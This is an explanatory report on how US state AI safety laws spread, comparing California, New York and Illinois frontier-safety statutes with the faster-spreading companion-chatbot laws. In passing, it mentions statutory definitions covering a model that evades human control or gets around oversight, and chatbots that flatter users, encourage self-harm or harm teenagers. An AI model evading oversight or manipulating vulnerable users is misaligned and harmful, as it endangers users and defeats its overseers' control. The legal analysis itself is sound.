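# How AI Safety Laws Spread Between Jurisdictions and What Shapes Their Content

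## What AI safety laws are and how policies spread

AI safety laws are statutes that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In the United States, most of them come from state legislatures because Congress has not enacted a general AI law. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state AI policy, reports that states had one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Many of the newer laws resemble each other. In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first state statute on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

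Saying that a law spread from one state to another is a causal claim, and resemblance between the laws is not enough to support it. Legislators in three states may pass similar laws because they reacted separately to the same news or listened to the same lobbyists. Political scientists study such claims as policy diffusion, in which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it.

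### Frontier safety and consumer protection

One AI statute often combines duties with quite different aims, so the spread of provisions can differ from the spread of whole laws.

A frontier-safety provision places a duty on developers of the most capable AI models and aims to prevent catastrophic harm. The standard example is in SB 53, which the AI legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. Large frontier developers are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in over $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1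 billion of property, and in which the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

A consumer-protection provision protects users, or people affected by a particular use of AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to hold humanlike, continuing conversations that meet social or emotional needs. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is artificial, regardless of the operator's revenue or computing power. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million under SB 53.

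Some provisions are hard to classify. The same chatbot law requires operators to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to publish details of it. This requirement resembles a frontier framework, since companies write and publicly describe their own safety procedures. But it aims to protect individual users, so it is best described as a consumer safety rule.

Whistleblower protection can serve either aim. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that the catastrophic-risk standard leaves out biased hiring and harm to children, which were also subjects of disclosures in 2024. A broader federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public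 safety or national security, as Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* explains.

Comparisons of state AI laws depend on what is counted. Connecticut's 2026 law, SB 5, defines "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" much as California and New York do, and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. But it requires no safety frameworks or incident reports, and the whistleblower section is part of a package on chatbots, hiring tools and social media, as FPF's *SB 5 in Five* describes. A tally of "frontier laws" could reasonably include or omit Connecticut. Consumer bills are also hard to classify. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, counts 113 consumer-protection bills and 72 child-safety bills as separate categories, but a chatbot rule for minors could plausibly go under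 either.

### From bill to law

Legislators introduce far more AI bills than they pass. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), citing a count by the tracking service MultiState, reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills from 2025, or 12%. Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. A single legislator can file a copy of another state's bill with almost no effort, so introductions are better evidence of which ideas are circulating than of which will become law.

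A bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. A veto, or the threat of one, can change what a policy looks like when it returns. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier attempt to regulate frontier models, and convened an expert working group. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed bill. In Connecticut, the Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2025, but it collapsed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. The state's 2026 law has a set of targeted duties instead of a single framework.

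One state can narrow a requirement by amending its bill while other states enact a broader version. An earlier draft of California's chatbot bill would have required a reminder to every user at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted version requires this reminder only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Connecticut, Washington and Georgia all require a three-hour disclosure for adults, FPF reports. Anyone tracing influence therefore has to compare drafts as well as final laws, though a match with a draft would not prove that anyone copied it.

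A bill is easier to pass when one party has a trifecta, meaning it controls the governorship and both legislative chambers. Before the November 2026 elections, there were 23 Republican and 16 Democratic trifectas, and 11 states had divided government, according to Ballotpedia's *Trifecta vulnerability in the 2026 elections*. A trifecta doesn't guarantee passage, though. Newsom and Lamont, both Democrats, resisted bills from Democratic legislatures.

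Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. SB 53 preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

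### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Diffusion is the process by which governments influence one another's policies, whether or not those policies become more alike. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, distinguishes it from convergence, the growing likeness of policies. Convergence can occur without any influence between governments. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, make the same point about government inventories of AI systems, which can have similar designs because of similar administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary. They argue that researchers need evidence of a relationship between adopters, such as a borrowed template or technical assistance, to identify a mechanism.

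Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four reasons why one government's policy might affect another's.

Learning means adopting a policy because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. For Gilardi, that evidence can concern the policy's effects, how hard it is to implement, or how much political support it attracts. Imitation means adopting a policy because another government has it, without evidence of its effects. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

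Competition means choosing a policy to gain or keep business, investment or talent that could go elsewhere. It can discourage a government from adopting a rule its neighbors don't have, or encourage it to adopt one when a shared standard brings benefits. Coercion is pressure from a more powerful government, by law, lawsuit, money or threat. For example, the federal government made states raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway funds.

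Shipan and Volden tested all four on antismoking rules. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and looked at three policies: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and restrictions on young people's access to tobacco. For each year in which a city still lacked a rule, they estimated its odds of adopting one. Examined one at a time, the mechanisms had these effects:

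| Mechanism | Measure | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population under other cities' rules | 49% higher for each 10-point rise |
| Competition | People within ten miles not under the rule, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation rise |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the rule | About three times as high if it does |
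| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law, or bars local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with preemption |

When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one model, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, mainly because much of what had looked like copying a bigger neighbor was learning from cities across the state. Imitation also faded faster than the other effects. With a two-year delay, its estimate fell by nearly another half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Bigger cities learned more and imitated less, with the imitation effect disappearing at a population of about 1.2 million, but they were no less susceptible to coercion.

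The study is a good guide to what to look for in AI legislation, but two of its measures need care. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn rather than learning itself. They justified this by pointing out that cities rarely repealed antismoking rules and that later research found the rules effective. They warn that without such evidence it is harder to say what a follower has learned, and AI laws don't have that evidence yet. California's first annual report on frontier AI incidents is due in 2027, and chatbot operators start their annual reports in July of that year. States that acted before these reports could have learned that such a law can pass, or that companies can operate under it, but not what the reports will show about harm. The coercion measure captures state governments stopping cities from acting, which is the reverse of a higher government forcing a policy to spread.

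When neighboring states adopt the same AI rule, the cause could be learning, imitation or competition, so their proximity doesn't show which one spread the rule. A review of more than 100 diffusion studies, which Gilardi summarizes, found that researchers used geographic proximity to measure learning in 10 cases, imitation in 11 and competition in 3.

### Copying, competition, experts and lobbyists

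The most visible forces in AI legislation do not match the four mechanisms one to one. Copied text, for example, can result from either imitation or learning, because a drafter who has studied how a law works may copy the same paragraph as one who simply admires California. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses citations to track influence among the 35 states and Puerto Rico that have issued AI guidance for schools since Oregon began in August 2023. Copied text and citations can show which documents the writers consulted, but other evidence is needed to show why they borrowed from them.

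Expert networks help policies spread, mainly through learning. *Regulating AI* finds that 31 states have set up AI committees by legislation or executive order, and that 18 of these have published reports. Das and Guha note that professional networks also carry ideas between governments, along with norms about what good regulation looks like. A state that follows such a norm without evidence of results is closer to imitating than learning.

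Policies also spread through competition between states. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that legislators arguing for a new policy often point to competitor states, especially neighbors, and that they often do so because they fear losing residents and firms.

Lobbyists can carry a policy from one jurisdiction to another, block it or change it. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The tobacco industry lobbied to block policies. When it could not defeat local rules city by city, it pressed state governments to preempt them, which turned lobbying into coercion. This tactic could backfire, as it did in North Carolina, where the preemption law left localities three months to pass their own rules. They passed 89, compared with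 16 in all the years before, according to Shipan and Volden. Federal pressure on state AI laws is a similar form of coercion, with the federal government pressing states as states pressed localities.

If these accounts are right, each force should leave a different pattern, although several may act on the same bill.

| Force | Who adopts | When | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Legislatures with few staff, following a prominent state | Soon after the leader acts | Little; definitions and thresholds stay the same even where they fit badly |
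| Competition | States with little AI business to lose, or whose rivals already have the rule | Often late, after rivals move | Costly duties shrink or move into line with a rival's |
| Expert networks | States with expert committees or well-staffed legislatures | After reports or results appear | Technical details, as evidence improves |
| Lobbying | States where supporters are organized and the industry is weak or consents | When a sponsor and a draft are ready | The duties that cost the affected industry most |
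| Federal pressure | States least exposed to lawsuits or lost funds | Delay after a credible threat, or a rush before a ban | The provisions that federal officials target |

### Legal spread and company-wide compliance

A rule can also affect people in places that never adopt it, because a company may apply one jurisdiction's rule everywhere it operates. This is company-wide compliance, while legal spread is the adoption of a similar law elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call legal spread of European Union rules the *de jure* effect and company-wide compliance with them the *de facto* effect. They expect companies to comply everywhere when the regulated market is too large to abandon and separate product versions cost more than a single compliant one. Separate versions of some AI systems would be expensive because developers would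 have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology.

This reasoning suggests that the two classes of provision should differ in how easily companies can limit compliance to one state. A safety framework on a company's website is public everywhere, and the testing behind it concerns a model that the company may sell in every state. A chatbot notice is easier to limit to users in one state. Operators may still prefer to treat all users the same way, and FPF suggests that Connecticut's hourly reminder for minors could become the default for adults as well.

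Each kind of reach affects the other. A company that already complies everywhere has less to lose from a second, similar law, and Siegmann and Anderljung count this among the reasons for legal spread. OpenAI's conduct fits this account. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that the company endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing similar earlier efforts, and that it described a "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Company-wide compliance may also weaken the case for a second law, since residents elsewhere already get part of the benefit, though they have no enforcer of their own. A Texan can read a framework that a company published to satisfy California, but if the company breaks its promises, only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

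## The view that consumer protection spreads and frontier safety lags

California and New York each enacted a companion-chatbot law and a frontier-safety law in 2025. The companion-chatbot laws then spread much faster. By September 2026 twelve states had them, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson of DLA Piper, 2026). Ten states had thus joined California and New York, while only Illinois had added a full frontier-safety law.

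One explanation is that legislators readily copy or reinvent rules that protect identifiable people from familiar harms, but hesitate over rules against catastrophes that have not happened. The pattern described in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) fits this view. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), found that states run by either party prioritized consumer protection in 2026, while only Democratic-run states were advancing frontier rules, and they were doing so slowly.

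### Why consumer rules might travel more easily

Supporters of chatbot laws can point to specific people who were harmed. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California called its second chatbot statute Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second chatbot law in October 2026, she supported it by sharing a letter from a California mother who had lost her 16-year-old son, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). Supporters of a frontier-safety bill have no comparable cases to cite, because the catastrophes that SB 53 covers are still hypothetical.

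Governors also seem to think voters care about children's use of AI. Hochul signed six days before she was up for re-election. Newsom, signing Adam's Law and a dozen other child-safety bills, told reporters that parents "can't compete" with the engineering behind these products. Both cases are evidence of what politicians believe about voters, and that belief may be enough to advance a bill.

State attorneys general already police deceptive and unsafe products, so a chatbot law needs no new agency. Kentucky's attorney general brought a chatbot case under existing privacy and deceptive-practices law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection statutes in October 2026. Attorneys general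 from 42 states had earlier written to AI developers that flattering and delusional chatbot outputs are "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine a user's choices. A state that can already sue also has less need of a new statute, but such lawsuits come after someone has been hurt, while a statute can set duties in advance.

The early chatbot rules also take little technical skill to enforce. An investigator with a phone and a clock can check whether a notice appears every three hours. But few states employ the specialists needed to judge whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

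Both Republicans and Democrats sponsor chatbot bills. In March 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed Republican sponsors for bills that had passed a chamber in Arizona, Georgia and Maryland, and Democratic sponsors for bills in California and Hawaii. But Brennen found that only 31% of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025. Republicans and Democrats were working on the same subjects in separate bills, mostly in states that one party controlled.

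Frontier safety does not always divide the parties either. The Illinois bill drew nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). So far, however, no Republican-run state has enacted a frontier safety law, so nobody knows how such a bill would fare there if its sponsors had a majority.

### What the counts show

Chatbot legislation grew in a year when AI legislation as a whole reached fewer states. By Brennen's count, states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting at least one fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29. The full-year totals for 2025 were 159 laws and 46 states.

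The 2026 figures have risen since July. California had enacted no AI laws by then but has since passed several, bringing the total to at least 30 states. Ten of the 21 states without a law in July were still in session, so the year's total can't exceed 39 unless a legislature that had adjourned reconvened. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, still described state AI regulation as expanding in its annual survey in December (CCIA (2026)), and it too noted interest from both parties.

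Companion chatbots were the most active subject. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them. Fourteen states had enacted companion-chatbot "or similar" laws by July, six with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican ones. For 2025, NYU counted two states, both Democratic. The autumn laws in California and New York bring the 2026 enactments to at least 16, though both states already had chatbot rules.

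The count of two states followed by 14 more depends partly on definitions. Gluck and Fryc also list 2025 chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and Republicans were the lead sponsors of the New Hampshire and Utah laws. The DLA Piper list uses a stricter definition of a companion-chatbot law and has ten newcomers. Democrats hold trifectas in six of them (Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) and Republicans in four (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). The Republican majority in the NYU count therefore seems to come from the "similar" laws. Both counts support the claim that the subject crosses party lines, but only the NYU count suggests that Republican states took it up more widely.

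States enacted 14 of more than 100 chatbot bills, or under 14%, which is close to the 12% of all AI bills they enacted in 2025. Chatbot bills were therefore not unusually likely to pass, but there were many more of them than frontier safety bills. They had appeared in 34 states by March, according to Gluck and Fryc. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists six states with new frontier safety bills, one of which, Illinois, enacted a law. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but they suggest that frontier rules lagged mainly because few legislators proposed them. That would fit the argument about visible harm, which ought to affect what legislators choose to work on before it affects how they vote.

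### How chatbot laws changed as they spread

The two original 2025 laws already differed. New York's law covers users of every age and requires a notice at the start of a session and every three hours after that, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. The attorney general enforces it. California's law focused on minors and allowed private lawsuits. Later states combined parts of both and added their own provisions. The variants below come mainly from Tobey and colleagues and from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

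| Provision | New York, 2025 | California, 2025 | Later laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours, all users | Every three hours, known minors | All users in Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island; minors only in Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon; hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults in Connecticut and Washington |
| Crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Also violence toward others in Connecticut and Rhode Island; eating disorders in Georgia and Washington |
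| Extra protection for minors | None | Limits on sexual content | Often limits on emotional manipulation, and parental controls; none in Rhode Island |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | Users in Oregon; users and the attorney general in Washington |

All twelve states require disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The three-hour interval also recurs from state to state, though legislators changed who receives the reminder. The laws vary most in how much a company pays for a violation and how much it must know about its users.

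Washington's HB 2225 is stricter than either original. It bars chatbots from expressly presenting themselves as human to any user, and it requires hourly reminders for minors, three times as frequent as California's were. It also has a wide reach, and *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could end up running a regulated "companion".

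Oregon's SB 1546 relies on private lawsuits with statutory damages, which a user can claim without proving the size of a loss. California's SB 243 already had a private right of action, though Engine, which lobbies for startups, calls Oregon's the first chatbot law with one. Oregon's more original provision requires operators to intervene further when users keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to help. Operators must use clinical best practices to decide how.

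The private right to sue has not spread far beyond the West Coast. Gluck and Fryc list the attorney general as the only enforcer in the March versions of bills from Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa, and all four states later enacted chatbot laws. Hawaii's House had passed a rival bill that would have let users sue, but the state enacted the Senate's version.

Sources conflict on whether Tennessee has criminalized some chatbots. Engine reports that the state enacted SB 1493, which would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, with $150,000 in damages for private plaintiffs. That would be by far the harshest chatbot law in the country. But MultiState's list of states with companion-chatbot laws omits Tennessee, and Tobey and colleagues mention the state only for a law on chatbots that pose as mental-health professionals.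 Engine also reports that Tennessee commissioned a study of chatbot regulation in the same session, which would be odd if the state had just passed a felony statute. Tennessee's criminal penalty is therefore weak evidence of how chatbot law has changed, and even by Engine's account no other state has one.

Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. The partisan divide on age checks is less clear among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues compare. By September, only Georgia and Colorado, which Democrats run, had required operators to estimate users' ages. Most of the others applied their rules for minors only when an operator knew, or had reason to know, that a user was under 18.

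California and New York, the two Democratic states that started the trend, then moved toward age checks, which Republicans had favored. Adam's Law requires operators to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York requires operators to offer several ways of checking age, including at least one that does not need a government ID.

An idea can fail in one state and become law in another. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Connecticut's 2026 law uses nearly the same test, barring companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of listed harms. The other states mostly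 require reasonable measures to prevent bad outputs, a standard a company can meet even if its safeguards sometimes fail.

### Deepfakes, health insurers and prices

Other narrow consumer rules have crossed party lines, though not all of them offer states a common model. The most widespread of these rules cover sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Engine reports that dozens of states legislated on nonconsensual intimate images in 2025. Washington added a law on sexually explicit deepfakes in 2026. Since May 2026, a federal statute has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. California's AB 621 also extends liability to companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone has notified them.

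States enacted at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, including in Republican-run Iowa and Democratic-run Washington. Colorado's law bars insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated data about groups, and it requires a qualified person to make the final decision when an AI system recommends a denial. These rules are easy to explain to voters, and regulators can enforce them without inspecting the AI model.

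Pricing laws are less settled. New York began in 2025 with a disclosure rule for prices that an algorithm sets from a customer's personal data, and the National Retail Federation challenged it as a violation of free speech. Connecticut, Nebraska and Maryland have since passed their own limits. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act. Legislators in both parties wanted to act on prices, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills ranging from simple notices to bans on using protected characteristics to set prices, with disagreement even over what to call the practice.

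### Subject or narrowness

Algorithmic-discrimination laws are the main problem for the view that a law spreads because of its subject. These laws require companies to guard against bias when automated systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. They protect ordinary people from a recognizable harm, and attorneys general can enforce them. If consumer protection laws spread because of their subject, algorithmic-discrimination laws should have spread too.

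Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination failed nearly everywhere. No state passed a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), and Virginia's governor vetoed the closest attempt. Colorado replaced its own 2024 act with a lighter one before the original took effect. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in the 2026 sessions. New York's Senate was an exception, passing a bill on the Colorado model and sending it to the Assembly in June.

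A law's narrowness explains this better than its subject does. A broad discrimination law imposes duties on every bank, employer, landlord and hospital that uses an automated tool, so each has a reason to oppose it. A chatbot law affects fewer businesses, although some chatbot laws cover a wide range of products. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it was designed as a companion. Most of the 2026 chatbot laws share a short list of duties that are fairly cheap to meet, while the discrimination laws required risk-management programs and impact assessments.

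Visible harm remains the better explanation for why frontier safety laws lagged behind chatbot laws. Narrowness can't explain the gap, because SB 53 covers only a handful of very large companies, which makes it narrower in coverage than any chatbot law. Federal pressure also helps explain it, since President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws exempted child safety.

Frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all Republican-run states, combined the two subjects. They would have required developers to publish a plan for protecting children alongside their plans for catastrophic risk. None of the three states had enacted one by July. Adding child safety was not enough to get frontier duties through those legislatures, but three failures prove little because many bills fail for reasons unrelated to their content.

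### Safety duties inside chatbot laws

The line between consumer protection and safety regulation became less clear in California in 2026. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the advocacy group Common Sense Media turned to a ballot measure. Supporters filed it within a week and reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI filed a competing measure. On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. It included age checks, parental controls and limits on emotional manipulation. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* reports that it also required independent audits of child-safety risks, with the results going to the attorney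 general.

The compromise angered other child-safety groups, which objected to its content and to a process that bypassed the legislature. By February 12 OpenAI had dropped the measure. In a joint statement, Encode and Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision and argued that industry should not write its own rules for protecting children. Although the measure never reached the ballot, much of its framework became law. Legislators built two bills on that framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), one of which, SB 1119, became Adam's Law on September 10. The Senate approved the final version 39–0, and OpenAI supported it.

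Adam's Law replaces SB 243's provisions for minors with something closer to a safety regime. From July 2027, an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot must complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires the operator to:

- evaluate physical, financial and severe psychological harm, along with privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination
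- describe its testing methods, and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks
- take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds
- publish a child safety policy and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents

By default, children can use the chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. A public prosecutor can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual harm.

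The bill's requirements became lighter as it moved through the legislature. The version the Assembly committee analyzed in July had annual audits, punitive damages and a process for researchers to study audit data, none of which is in the enacted text. A startup group had complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, and the final law exempts operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

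Adam's Law is the only US statute that requires risk assessments and child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Its duties to assess risk, publish a policy and take reports of incidents resemble those of frontier law, and it uses the same revenue figure as SB 53. Some of the same companies will have to build similar internal processes for both laws. Adam's Law also weakens one explanation for the spread of chatbot rules, because a state that copied it would need people who can judge a company's safety tests.

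New York's October law takes a simpler approach, listing a dozen "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, encouragement to keep secrets and claims to be a real person with emotions. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The list is easier to copy than California's system of assessments and audits, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. Gluck expects both laws to serve as possible models when legislatures return in 2027. By then New York's law will have only just taken effect, and California's first audits may still be two years away.

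## The view that a frontier-safety template is spreading

Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have full frontier-safety laws, but these laws are much more alike than the chatbot laws. They use the same thresholds to determine which developers must comply, and they define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Several analysts conclude that the three states share a template, a common legal text that other legislatures can adopt with small changes.

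In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) apply this view to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They report that RAISE copies SB 53 directly in many places, including most of the findings that explain what the legislature intended. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's rapid alignment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", a play on the Brussels Effect.

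The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine counts Illinois as the third state to use "the same core regulatory template". The firm adds that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. This second claim is about how companies comply, so it could hold even if no fourth state passed a frontier law.

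Law firms also judge how similar the laws are from the point of view of the companies they advise. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) tells developers that compliance programs built for California and New York should need only modest changes for Illinois. But laws can be easy to comply with together and still differ in how well they protect the public.

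### Four texts compared

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, introduced on January 8, 2026, became law on March 27, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The June version therefore shows what New York's legislators chose before they adopted California's wording.

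The Illinois figures below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The California and New York figures come mainly from Latham & Watkins and from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, which also describes the first version of New York's act.

| Provision | California SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
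|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Train a model with over 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Spend over $100 million a year on computing | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harm the law targets | Catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Critical harm", with stricter tests of the developer's responsibility | Catastrophic risk, as in California | Catastrophic risk, as in California |
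| Safety document | Published framework | Safety and security protocol, with less detail required | Published framework | Published framework |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Limit on release | None | Ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Wider range of incidents | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
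| Registration with the state | No | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three enacted laws differ further in who receives the reports, who checks the company's work and when the duties begin.

| Provision | California SB 53 | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
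|---|---|---|---|
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
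| How the rules can change | Department of Technology recommends new definitions | Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting duties | Emergency agency recommends changes to legislators |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

### Clauses copied, dropped and added

New York and Illinois copied the parts of SB 53 that define who must comply and what counts as a catastrophe, including the exceptions. All three laws exclude risks from information people can already find elsewhere, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the AI model did not materially contribute to that harm.

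The duty to publish a framework also changed little. The Illinois act requires a large developer to describe how it tests for risks and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behavior) from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight. Companies choose their own methods and must then keep their commitments, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note of California and New York.

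None of the three states sets a maximum level of risk or approves models before release. New York's first version came closest, because it banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Dropping the ban changed the law more than cutting the penalties did, because the ban would have let New York act against a developer whose model was too dangerous. Under the amended law, the state can penalize a developer for a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise, but a developer that honestly describes a large risk does not break the law by releasing the model.

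The cut in penalties was still steep. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the amendments lowered the maximum penalty for a repeat violation from 6% of a year's revenue to 0.6%. The share is even smaller for most companies that can train such models, because they earn far more than the $500 million threshold. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that Hochul moved toward SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

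New York's final law is weaker than its first version but stricter than California's in two respects. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations can be up to three times as high. The law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit could help RAISE survive a constitutional challenge based on interstate commerce, which makes it a useful clause for other states to borrow.

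Influence may also have run from New York to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) observed that SB 53 mirrored the bill New York's legislature had already approved. At that point both bills required developers to write down their safety practices and report incidents, but their thresholds and definitions differed. Most of the wording they now share dates from New York's amendments.

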